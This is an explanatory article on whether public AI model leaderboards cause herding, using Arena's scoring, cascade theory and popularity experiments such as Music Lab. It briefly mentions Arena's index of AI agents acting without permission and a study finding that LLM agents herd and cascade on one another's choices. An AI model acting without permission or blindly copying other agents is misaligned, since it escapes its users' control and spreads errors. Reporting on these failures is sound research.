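# How public AI model leaderboards cause herding in what people adopt and what developers optimize

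## Model rankings, their readers, and what counts as herding

An AI model leaderboard is a public, regularly updated ranking of AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hundreds of models are on the market and few people can test more than a handful, so many consult a ranking first. Everyone who consults it sees the same order. Buyers may crowd onto the top-ranked model even if it got there by chance, and the companies that build models may all work on whatever raises a model's rank. Economists call this kind of crowd-following herding. It is hard to establish whether leaderboards cause much of it, because people who read the same ranking and make the same choice may be right.

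### Three kinds of ranking

A benchmark leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. One such leaderboard covers programming with the Ruby on Rails web framework. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks, 63 runs in all. It succeeded in 58 runs (92%), tying with Claude Opus 5 for first place. Such scores are easy to compare because every model faces the same tasks, but they measure performance on those tasks only. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* also warns of contamination, in which a model that saw the test questions during training can score well from memory.

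An arena leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Votes aren't checked against an answer key, so an arena score measures visitors' preferences on whatever questions they ask. NVIDIA recommends arenas for subjective judgments, such as which of two captions reads better, and benchmarks for questions with a correct answer.

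A usage ranking orders models by how much people use them. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counts downloads and likes. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, counts tokens, the word fragments that models process. Quality affects these counts, but so do price, marketing, default settings and habit. The counts are also an imprecise measure of how many people use a model, since one company that runs it around the clock can outweigh thousands of casual users.

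A ranking's potential to cause herding depends mostly on whether earlier choices feed into its score. Benchmark scores don't include them. Arena tries to keep them out by counting only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. A voter who can't tell which answer came from the leader can't favour it for leading. Earlier choices can still have a small effect, because since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from chats that a user had already begun with a model and that Arena then turned into anonymous contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that models from the same company as the one in the earlier chat had an advantage in these contests, and that Arena added a term to its statistical model to absorb it. A usage ranking has no such safeguards. It counts adoption itself, so anyone who picks a model because it is popular raises the count that the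 next reader sees.

Many people read leaderboards to choose a model. Arena's (2026) help pages say visitors can use its leaderboards to find top models for their field or profession, and its overview page comes close to a buying guide. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) labelled the top-ranked model "Frontier", a model at a tenth of the price "Daily Driver", and one at a hundredth of the price "Efficient". Hugging Face likewise describes finding the best model for a specific use as the common purpose of leaderboards, though it advises readers to look at several and then run their own tests. Model developers read the same tables to see where they stand. Investors and journalists read them too, and TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* credits Arena with influencing "funding, launches, and PR cycles".

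### How votes become scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model i gets one number, its rating Ri. Leaving ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers model i's answer to model j's depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

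When the two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. When i leads by 400 points, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

The ratings are calculated by working backwards from the votes. *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes them as the coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts wins, chosen so that the predicted probabilities best fit the recorded votes. With only two models, if one wins 503 contests out of 1,000, its lead is 400 × log10(503/497), or about 2 points. With hundreds of models, many pairs may meet rarely or never, so the regression compares them through their common opponents. Only the gaps between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every model changes no prediction. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the rescaling that gives the ratings their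 chess-like size "purely cosmetic".

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena results from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), listed the top two models in Arena's overall text ranking for August 31 to September 6, 2026, as Claude Fable 5 with 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505. In the formula, that 2-point gap gives an exponent of −0.005 and a win rate of 50.3%, so voters would prefer Fable in about 503 of every thousand contests between them. A listing on Arena's own site from around the same date had the two models at 1506 and 1505, which implies a win rate of 50.1%.

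No user could notice a difference of six votes in a thousand in daily work. The votes also didn't show reliably which model was ahead, because the lead was smaller than either model's margin of error, which IT之家 reported as 5 points for Fable and 4 for Opus. The order still mattered in practice, because anyone who simply chose the top model, Fable, paid twice the price of Opus. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Opus cost $5 and $25.

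| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Where the gap occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | First over second, Arena's own listing, about September 2026 |
| 2 | 50.3% | First over second, IT之家's digest, early September 2026 |
| 7 | 51.0% | First over second, November 22, 2026 |
| 15 | 52.2% | First over tenth, early September 2026 |
| 109 | 65.2% | First over third, front-end web development, early September 2026 |

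The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising. In September, the top ten models' scores were so close that voters would have chosen the tenth model over the first nearly 48% of the time. Readers can't see this from a numbered list, where the step from first to second looks the same whether the lead is 2 points or 100.

### From research project to business

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025 it began to sell AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how Arena's users judge their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, but noted that customers pay by consumption, so the income may not recur. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million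 Series B* (2026), a report on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, put the company's valuation at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October, when Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the new round. Arena introduced an Alignment Index alongside the October funding, which ranks AI agents on failures such as acting without permission.

Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Visitors use the site for free, and Arena makes its money from businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks. These developers pay to learn how Arena's voters see them, which suggests that they care a good deal about voters' opinions, though it doesn't prove any bias in the scores.

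### Herding as a difference between two worlds

Take the September ranking again and imagine two worlds. Both contain the same two models, with the same abilities and the same prices. The same companies are choosing between them, and each company has run the same tests of its own. In the first world the votes put Fable at 1507 and Opus at 1505. In the second, a slightly different set of visitors turned up that month, and the two models changed places. Herding is the difference in what people then choose:

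herding effect = (share choosing Fable when it ranks first) − (share choosing Fable when it ranks second)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 companies pick Fable in the first world and 450 do in the second. The effect is 15 percentage points, equivalent to 150 companies whose choice depended on which visitors happened to vote. If 600 pick Fable in both worlds, the effect is zero, even though most companies chose the same model.

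Under this definition, herding is a response out of proportion to the evidence. A 2-point lead is almost no evidence of which model is better, so it would barely sway a reader who had done some testing and understood the scores. A swing of 150 companies would mean that many of them were reacting to the model's position. Herding in this sense can still be sensible. A small firm with no time for testing may do well enough by taking the top model, and under some conditions a whole sequence of people can reasonably set aside their own evidence and copy those before them, which economists call an information cascade.

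A concentrated market is weak evidence of herding, because people also converge on the same model for other reasons, most commonly good shared information. In the same week of September, on Arena's separate ranking for front-end web development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1797 points, give or take 24, and Claude Opus 5 was third at 1688, give or take 8. At those scores, voters would prefer Astra to Opus 5 about 65% of the time, and ordinary luck would not reverse their order. If web developers flocked to Astra, many would have chosen it after their own trials anyway, and the ranking only spared them the testing.

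The pull of a large user base is harder to classify. A popular model attracts tutorials, plug-ins and well-tried prompts, and companies can more easily hire people who already know it. Economists call these network effects, meaning that the product becomes more useful to each user as others join. A company that picks the popular model for these reasons gets a real benefit, and would be right to want that benefit even if it knew the model was no better than its rival. But luck may have given the model its early lead. In the world where Fable came first, it gathers users, the tools follow, and a year later a newcomer has sound reasons to choose it, though the same reasons would have favoured Opus in the other world.

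Separating the two effects requires a comparison that holds the user base fixed. In practice, this means looking at choices soon after models change places in the ranking, before their user bases have had time to diverge. Over longer periods the effects mix, and either could preserve a lead that began by accident. The effects are especially hard to separate in usage rankings, because a high download count suggests that a model is good and also shows a newcomer how many other people use it. A person who follows the ranking could be doing so for either reason.

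Researchers can't observe the same market both with and without a ranking's influence, but they can approximate the comparison by randomly showing people different rankings or by studying moments when near-equal models change places. A correlation between rank and use isn't enough to show that the ranking influenced use, because better models tend both to rank higher and to win more users. A new release also often brings press coverage and a leaderboard entry within days of each other, so use could rise even if no one looked at the ranking.

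### Adopters and model developers

Adopters and developers might both herd, but they make different decisions. An adopter is anyone who picks a model to use: a programmer, a company, a researcher who needs a model to study, or an AI agent that hands part of its work to another model. Adopters choose among existing models, and some can switch in an afternoon. If they herd, use becomes concentrated in a few models.

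A model developer, meaning an organization that trains and releases models, decides what its next model should be good at. That takes months and is hard to undo. Herding among developers would show up as similar strengths and weaknesses in rival companies' models.

Developers also see more of the ranking than adopters, who see only the finished table. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer may enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on it, from the same voters who rank released models, unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer, along with conversation data to help improve the model. Developers may test several variants this way before releasing one.

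The two-world test works less well for developers. It would detect one kind of herding, where rivals copy the style of a model that ranked first by luck. But a developer who wants a high Arena score wants it in both worlds, because the voters and the formula are the same in each. Detecting that pull requires changing the scoring rule, for example by asking what companies would have worked on if the most-watched ranking had rewarded accurate citations rather than preferred answers. The difference from what they actually worked on is the ranking's influence on development. Some of that influence may be healthy, since a company that trains toward votes is serving its customers if the votes reflect what they want. It can be called herding when a company pursues the score further than its own knowledge of its users would justify.

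Adopters and developers give each other reasons to watch the rankings. When more adopters choose the top-ranked model, a developer gains more by reaching first place. But the link is weak because developers also face pressure from investors and the press, and they could keep optimizing for a ranking that most buyers had stopped reading. Evidence that one group herds therefore doesn't show that the other does.

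## Information cascades and whether a leaderboard can start one

Adopters can herd even when each of them reasons sensibly. Two economics papers from 1992 showed how people who each have some evidence of their own can all end up copying a few early choices, leaving most of their evidence unused. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gave the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. They all start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is the better one, and each has also had a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. But the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes in. The second person works out that the first must have had a tip for A. That cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person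 learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did, as does everyone after. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this pattern an informational cascade. They defined a cascade as a situation in which a person acts the same way regardless of their private signal, meaning the evidence only that person has.

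### From private tests to copying

Both papers predate AI leaderboards by decades, but the simplest version of the 1992 model applies to AI models with only the labels changed. Suppose AI models A and B cost the same and one is better for everybody. Before any testing, each is equally likely to be better. Companies choose one after another. Each runs its own small test, which points to the better model 70% of the time, and can see which model each earlier company chose but not their test results. A company whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin.

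Each company combines its evidence by Bayes' rule:

odds that A is better = (chance of seeing this evidence if A is better) / (chance of seeing it if B is better)

A single test result favoring A gives odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or a 70% chance, that A is better. Each result favoring B multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, so one result favoring each model brings them back to even.

The first company has only its own test to go on, so it follows that test, and everyone watching can infer the result from its choice. Suppose it chooses A. The second company also chooses A if its own test favours A, but if its test favours B, the evidence is balanced and it tosses the coin.

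Suppose the first two companies have chosen A and the third company's test favours B. The chance that the first two would both choose A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595, if A is better, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195, if B is better. Their choices therefore put the odds at about 3.05 to 1 in favour of A. The third company's own test cuts the odds to about 1.31 to 1, which still leaves A with a 57% chance of being better. The third company therefore chooses A whatever its test shows. The fourth company can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third choice. It does the same calculation and chooses A, as does every company after it.

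If the first two companies choose differently, their tests must have disagreed. The results cancel, so the third company is in the same position as the first. This happens 21% of the time, so each pair of companies has a 79% chance of starting a cascade. The chance that ten companies choose without starting one is 0.21 to the fifth power, or 0.04%.

Because every split restarts the process at the same odds, the share of cascades that settle on the worse model is simply

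0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 24.7%

The general formula in the 1992 paper gives the same answer. For tests that are right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)). When p is 0.9, that chance falls to 6%.

The 24.7% figure assumes that undecided people flip a coin. Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, instead assume that they follow their own test result. Two matching choices then always reflect two matching test results, and the chance of a wrong cascade drops to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or 15.5%. Cascades still form, and they are wrong far more often than the crowd's combined evidence would justify.

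### Seeing choices and seeing evidence

A company that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps a little. Seeing their test results would help much more. If the first eleven companies published their results and the twelfth went with the majority of those results, it would be wrong only if six or more of the eleven tests were wrong. The chance of exactly k wrong tests is C(11, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k tests out of eleven. This gives 5.7% for six, 1.7% for seven and 0.4% for eight or more, a total of 7.8%.

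With a few hundred published results, the error would fall almost to zero. In a cascade it is still 24.7% for the thousandth company, because only the first few choices carried any information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research since 1992, calculate that people who see only others' choices get less than half of the possible improvement, whatever the quality of the private signals. In the 70% example, they get about 18%.

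The order of the tests also matters much more when companies don't publish their results. If the first two tests favour A and the next twenty favour B, every company chooses A. Had the same tests come in the opposite order, every company would have chosen B. With published results, companies would end up choosing B in either order.

### Four premises, three kinds of ranking

The model assumes that people choose in sequence and see earlier choices, that the evidence behind those choices stays hidden, that the options are coarse, and that nobody is sure which option is better. The table shows how well each assumption fits the three kinds of leaderboard. Its entries are inferred from how each ranking works, since none of the cascade papers studied adopters of AI models.

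| Premise | Arena leaderboard | Benchmark leaderboard | Usage ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later people see earlier choices | No, voters judge unnamed answers | No, nobody's choice enters the score | Yes, the count consists of earlier choices |
| The evidence stays hidden | Mostly no, the score pools the votes | Mostly no, the score is a test result | Yes, a count omits the reasons |
| Choices are coarse | Yes, a voter prefers one answer or calls a tie | Yes for readers, who usually pick one model | Mostly, though users can split their work |
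| Quality is uncertain | Yes, above all near the top | Yes, for work unlike the test | Yes |

The most important condition for an information cascade is that people can see earlier choices, and Arena votes don't meet it. Voters see neither the models' names nor a running tally when they vote, so they can't copy earlier votes, and the thousandth vote reflects as much independent judgment as the first.

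A model by Haddadan and Gao helps estimate how much blind voting reduces herding. In it, raters compare pairs of items and see how earlier raters compared the same pair. Once one item leads by two votes, all later raters copy the majority. If each Arena vote between September's first and tenth models is a signal that is right 52.2% of the time, raters who saw earlier votes would settle on the wrong order in about 46% of cases, compared with about 9% for a thousand blind votes. Haddadan and Gao also prove that even when raters settle on the wrong order for many pairs, combining all the comparisons can still yield a short list that contains the best items. To narrow that list to a handful, they add a few "stubborn" raters who use only their own signals, as all Arena voters more or less do.

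Blind voting only removes errors that differ from voter to voter. If most of Arena's visitors share a taste that a hospital or a law firm doesn't, more votes will measure that taste more precisely without bringing the score closer to what either of them needs.

Benchmark scores don't come from a crowd, and readers can often inspect some of the evidence behind both kinds of leaderboard. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the ranking code is open and the company releases a fraction of its data, so outsiders can audit the scores to some extent. This makes leaderboards much more like the eleven companies that published their results than like the line outside the restaurant.

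### When everyone reads the same score

People can use a score badly even when the method that produced it is sound. Once Arena or a benchmark publishes a ranking, every adopter sees the same one, so any error in it can mislead all of them at once.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a shared signal to the 1992 model in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. They studied AI-generated labels that indicate to social media users whether a news story is likely to be true. A leaderboard resembles such a label because it is one public judgment that everybody sees before choosing. They found that if the shared signal is at least as accurate as a person's private signal, the first person follows it regardless of their own evidence, and so does everybody else. The cascade starts at once, and nobody's choice reveals their private evidence.

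Suppose a ranking puts the better of two models first 75% of the time, and each company's own test is right 70% of the time. Each company does best for itself by following the ranking. If a thousand companies relied on their own tests, about 300 would choose the worse model. If they all followed the ranking, there would be a 25% chance that all thousand chose the worse model and a 75% chance that none did.

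By the formulas of Lu and colleagues, companies would do better as a group if they gave the ranking slightly less weight than their own tests, because the early choices would then reveal some private evidence. The group would overturn a wrong ranking 62% of the time and keep to a right one 89% of the time, for an overall success rate of 82%. Following the ranking outright is better for the group only when the ranking is right more than about 84.5% of the time. But a company that knows the ranking is more accurate than its own test has no selfish reason to favour the test, since the benefit goes to companies that choose later.

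A mediocre public signal can even leave later adopters worse off than no public signal. If the ranking in this example were right 71% of the time, everyone would follow it and the long-run error rate would be 29%, compared with 24.7% if companies could watch only each other. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch warned of this possibility in 1992, suggesting that sketchy early reports about the benefits of oat bran might do more harm than good by setting off fads.

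Agreement among people who read the same ranking is also easy to mistake for independent evidence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies use a model only because it ranks first. Their choices add no evidence beyond the ranking, but an observer may count them as 900 separate endorsements. Lu and colleagues show that an observer who treats such choices as independent grows more confident without limit as the crowd grows, even though the real evidence stops growing almost immediately.

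People don't weigh evidence quite as correctly as all of this assumes. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of judgments. In each sequence, 11 participants decided in turn whether a news story was true. In two of the experiment's three conditions, participants also saw an AI's prediction. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's unaided impressions only about 51.5%, so perfectly rational participants would have followed the AI every time. The average participant gave the AI's prediction about half the weight of their own impression, but more than three times the weight of one earlier participant's judgment. A minority gave the AI's prediction the most weight and would have cascaded on it immediately. When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its prediction were right well under half the time.

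People may discount leaderboards in the same way. All eight computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) treated rankings as "weak priors", a way to narrow the search before judging for themselves. Eight interviews are too few to show how adopters behave in general, but they suggest that errors in a ranking only partly influence its readers' judgments.

The theory also doesn't justify following a tiny lead, such as Fable's 2 points over Opus in September. A shared signal should override private evidence only if it is more reliable, so companies that had run a decent trial and still picked Fable because of those 2 points would be herding by mistake. A rational cascade would need a gap more like the 109 points in front-end web development.

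### Why usage rankings fit best

Download and token counts fit the premises of a cascade much better. OpenRouter says beside its rankings that they "measure adoption, not quality". A reader sees what others chose and has to guess why, like the people outside Banerjee's restaurants. The reader also doesn't need to see each choice in order. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in a footnote that a summary such as total sales can be enough, because in the simple model all that matters is how many more people adopted than rejected.

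Usage rankings only approximate that number, because one heavy customer can look like many and people who considered a model but passed on it aren't counted. In a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, described in the 2021 survey, people see only adoptions and don't know how many others have already chosen. They can then herd toward adopting a product but never toward rejecting it, because they can't tell an unpopular product from a new one. An AI model's release date, however, is usually public. If it has few downloads after six months, it looks as if many people turned it down, and others may avoid it for that reason alone.

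Token rankings should be a little less prone to cascades than download rankings, because they reflect some experience as well as first impressions. Someone who tries a model and deletes it still adds one to its download count, but if they stop sending it requests, they no longer add to its token count the following week. Experience doesn't fully prevent cascades, because people who are fairly happy with one model may never find out that another would have served them better.

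The survey also shows that people's actions reveal more of their evidence when their choices are fine enough to express how sure they are. In one of its examples, with signals that are right 70% of the time, increasing the number of evenly spaced options from three to five cuts the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two extremes. A company can similarly express how sure it is by sending 80% of its work to one model and 20% to another. But a usage ranking adds everyone's tokens together, so the reader can't see how any one company divided its work.

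Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to start later and less often when adopters want different things, because a stranger's choice is then less informative. A bank looking for a model to review contracts learns little from which model students like for homework. The bank may still follow the students if the ranking doesn't show who the users are.

The best evidence from before the current AI market concerns free software. Duan, Gu and Whinston, cited in the survey, found that downloads on the site CNET fell steeply from one place in the popularity ranking to the next. They argued that cascades explained this pattern better than several rival explanations. AI agents that choose tools or models could in principle copy each other too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that those with higher scores on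 a general intelligence index tended to be less susceptible to herding.

A wrong cascade would do the most harm when one model is much better than another but a short test misses the difference. For example, the worse model might do well in a week's trial but fail badly on unusual inputs. If the two models are nearly equal, a crowd that picks the worse one loses almost nothing. If one is obviously better, private tests will usually show it, so wrong cascades become rare.

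### Why cascades break easily

A cascade can rest on very little evidence, however many companies join it. In the 70% example, the millionth company to choose A has no better grounds than the third had. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to break a cascade of any length. Here, a published test that favoured B would only have to be right more than 57% of the time. A company whose own test also favoured B would then choose B, and companies' choices would start to reveal their evidence again. The next cascade might still be wrong, but repeated public signals make a correct one more likely. The 1992 paper simulated this with private signals that were right 75% of the time, and 81% of cascades were correct by the thousandth person. The figure rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98%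 with ten.

With network effects, by contrast, each new user strengthens the reason to choose the model, so a single bad test result won't drive people away. How quickly users leave after modest bad news is therefore a clue to why they were using the model.

By this reasoning, benchmark and arena leaderboards could correct cascades that usage rankings start, since every new score is public evidence. But the proof that repeated public evidence eventually leads everyone to the right choice requires each piece to be independent. Ten updates of one leaderboard repeat the same errors because they use the same tasks or the same pool of voters, so ten different tests would help more.

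New releases should unsettle cascades as well. In another example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5% chance that the better option changes after the hundredth person. With private signals that are right 90% of the time, the crowd switches sides in more than 9% of cases, because people know the old consensus rested on little evidence and go back to their own. In AI, the best option changes often. The investor Tunguz found in OpenRouter's weekly token counts that DeepSeek's early lead among open models gave way to MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026, and that launches from Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen and others then shifted the shares again. Fragile cascades would produce this turnover, but so would users simply moving to better models without any cascade. Frequent releases may well make cascades shorter rather than fewer, because each new model gets its own set of influential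 early adopters.

A serious objection to the claim that cascades are fragile is that it assumes people realize how many others were copying. The survey describes models by Bohren and by Eyster and Rabin in which people treat too many earlier choices as independent. Each additional follower then looks like new evidence, confidence keeps growing, and a wrong herd becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. A download count of ten million can easily lead people to make this mistake, because it doesn't show how many of those downloads came from people copying others.

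Anyone can try most models for very little money, but in the simple model private testing helps only if it is free. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if a test costs anything, the second company won't run one, because the result could at most offset the first company's choice, which gives no reason to choose differently. Everyone then copies the first company and inherits its 30% chance of error. In practice, testing can be worth an afternoon of someone's time because companies have different needs, and a trial on a company's own documents is better evidence of how well a model meets those needs than a stranger's choice is. The adopters most exposed to cascades are probably those who can't run a useful trial, because they lack the staff or because the qualities they care about take months to show.

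## Experiments on visible popularity and the lock-in of inferior choices

Cascade theory predicts that a crowd can settle on the worse of two options. A real market runs only once, but in 2004 and 2005 three researchers at Columbia University ran the same small market many times in parallel. Their experiment, usually called Music Lab, extends the two-world test of herding to eight worlds.

### Eight copies of one music market

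In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them visitors to a website for American teenagers. Participants could play any song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it for free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where each song also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded it. Every count started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same mix of people, so their results could differ only through chance and people's reactions to the counts.

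The researchers ran the market twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, with 7,192 people, those in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Each world had about 700 visitors.

To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists also apply to incomes:

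G = (average gap in market share between two songs) / (2 × average market share)

G is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and 47/48, or about 0.98, if one song takes them all. To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated the gap between each song's shares in two worlds, then averaged the gaps over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Some gap arises by chance even when nobody influences anybody, so they also split the people who saw no counts into two random halves, 1,000 times, and compared the halves in the same way.

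Visible counts raised inequality and unpredictability in both experiments. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that every world with a ranked list was more unequal than any world with a random grid, with Gini coefficients of 0.45 to 0.56 compared with 0.28 to 0.42. The coefficient was 0.19 among people in the second experiment who saw no counts. Ranking also raised unpredictability by about 50%, but this increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ .06).

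The ranked list worked largely by changing which songs people listened to. In the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing whichever song was currently the most popular. In the list, that chance was almost 50%, while a song in the middle had about a 5% chance. Part of this may have been due to the songs' positions rather than their popularity, since some visitors to any web page click on whatever is at the top. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of popularity. Leaderboards are nearly always sorted too, so their readers are exposed to both.

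Quality still had some effect on a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the others. A third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, hints that outcomes may be steadier when people try more songs. Participants who saw counts played 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, and success seemed less unpredictable, perhaps because good songs were less likely to go unheard.

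### Reversing the chart

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts falsified songs' download counts in an experiment with 12,207 participants. Some participants entered worlds where the researchers had inverted the popularity ranking after a start-up period. The most popular song swapped its rank and download count with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. After that, real downloads were added to the false counts.

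For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. The false chart also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and total downloads fell. The simple cascade model leaves out this harm because everyone in it adopts something. In the experiment, people who used their few plays on songs they didn't like often left without downloading any.

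This evidence suggests that a ranking error between two nearly equal AI models would quite likely persist, while a much better model would be more likely to recover from being ranked too low.

### Why a false lead can shrink

A falsely popular option can attract extra choosers and lose ground all the same. Van de Rijt argued in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that this is what usually happens. In the paper's terms, option B is better than option A if at least half of people would choose B when they don't know what others chose. For the crowd to lock in on A, it must reach a point where A is still ahead and

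chance that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

Suppose that 15% of people would choose A over B if left to themselves, but by accident 95% of the first group do. The second group gives equal weight to its own taste and the crowd's choices, so 55% choose A. A researcher who stopped there would report strong herding. But if the groups are the same size, A's overall share has already fallen to 75%. Only 45% of the third group then choose A, which lowers its overall share to 65%, and if the pattern continues, B eventually overtakes A.

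The result doesn't depend on the halfway rule. If each person gives weight w to the crowd's share for A, s, and the remaining weight to their natural taste for A, q, their chance of choosing A is (1 − w)q + ws. When w is below 1, this is at least s only if q is at least s. So for any w below 1, people who average in this way never keep an inferior option ahead permanently.

But they may take a very long time to correct it. Under this rule, A's excess share shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the total number of people who have chosen. For A to fall from 95% to below 50%, the crowd has to grow about fivefold if w is 0.5 and about 3,900-fold if w is 0.9.

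Permanent lock-in requires people to respond to a majority more sharply than an average would. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a case with two equally good options. Each newcomer asks three earlier adopters, picked at random, and follows their majority with probability p. If p is below 5/6, the market drifts back towards an even split. Above that, it settles at one of two stable shares:

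(1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1))) / 2

When p is 0.9, one option ends up with about 85% of the market and the other with 15%, and which one gets the larger share depends on early luck.

### Rereading the older experiments

Van de Rijt then revisited six studies that had made an option look popular although it was no better than its rival, or was worse. One of them, by Goeree and colleagues (2007), was a laboratory version of the 1992 cascade model. A computer secretly picked one of two urns, one with more red balls and one with more blue, and people in groups of 20 or 40 earned money for guessing correctly which it was. Each person in turn privately saw a ball from that urn, saw all earlier guesses, and then guessed. After a few matching guesses, perfectly rational players should ignore their own ball and copy the others. Many players followed their own ball instead, so their guesses revealed private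 evidence that a strict cascade would have hidden.

The table sets the share of earlier choices that favoured the popularized option beside the share of people who chose it after seeing them.

| Experiment | Earlier choices | Later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Asch's line-matching test, everyone else gives a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same test, one other person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
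| Cascade game, large majority for the wrong urn | 90% | 77% |
| Cascade game, smaller majority for the wrong urn | 64% | 57% |
| Two identical wines, one with better ratings | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with added vinegar, rated above an ordinary one | 88% | 17% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |

The second figure is lower in every row, as self-correction requires. But rows that start at or near 100% are weak evidence of self-correction, because a few dissenters are enough to lower the share. In the urn model with p at 0.9, a share of 100% would also fall, but only to 85%.

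The cascade games are a harder test because they show how people responded to two different majorities. If a straight line is drawn through those two points, wrong guesses would eventually fall to about a third, but the crowd would have to grow roughly 200-fold before a 90% majority for the wrong urn disappeared. The games ended after 40 guesses at most. Two points are weak evidence, but they support the direction of the correction better than its speed.

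Van de Rijt also reanalysed Music Lab, splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, popularity matched quality more closely in the later half. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ranked list. In the inverted worlds, the swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the worse song then lost ground to the better one. In the later half, the song that the researchers had moved from first place to last got more downloads than the song that replaced it, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

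Salganik and Watts had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that inequality and unpredictability would have stayed much the same if the experiments had run longer. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Unpredictability measures how much a song's market share differs between worlds, and a good song can take 12% in one world and 5% in another while coming first in both. Van de Rijt accepts that visible popularity exaggerates success in this way. The dispute is over whether it can keep a worse option above a better one, and the evidence leans against this for the original Music Lab worlds.

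### A longer experiment

None of the older studies ran until each option's share of choices stopped changing, so van de Rijt ran a new one with 5,068 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. They made seven choices, each between two pictures, song clips or pieces of text. One was between two film stars in an imaginary presidential election. Van de Rijt used a pilot study to select pairs that were hard to choose between, so that social influence would be most likely to affect the choices. Among participants who did not see how many others had chosen each option, between 31% and 41% chose the weaker one.

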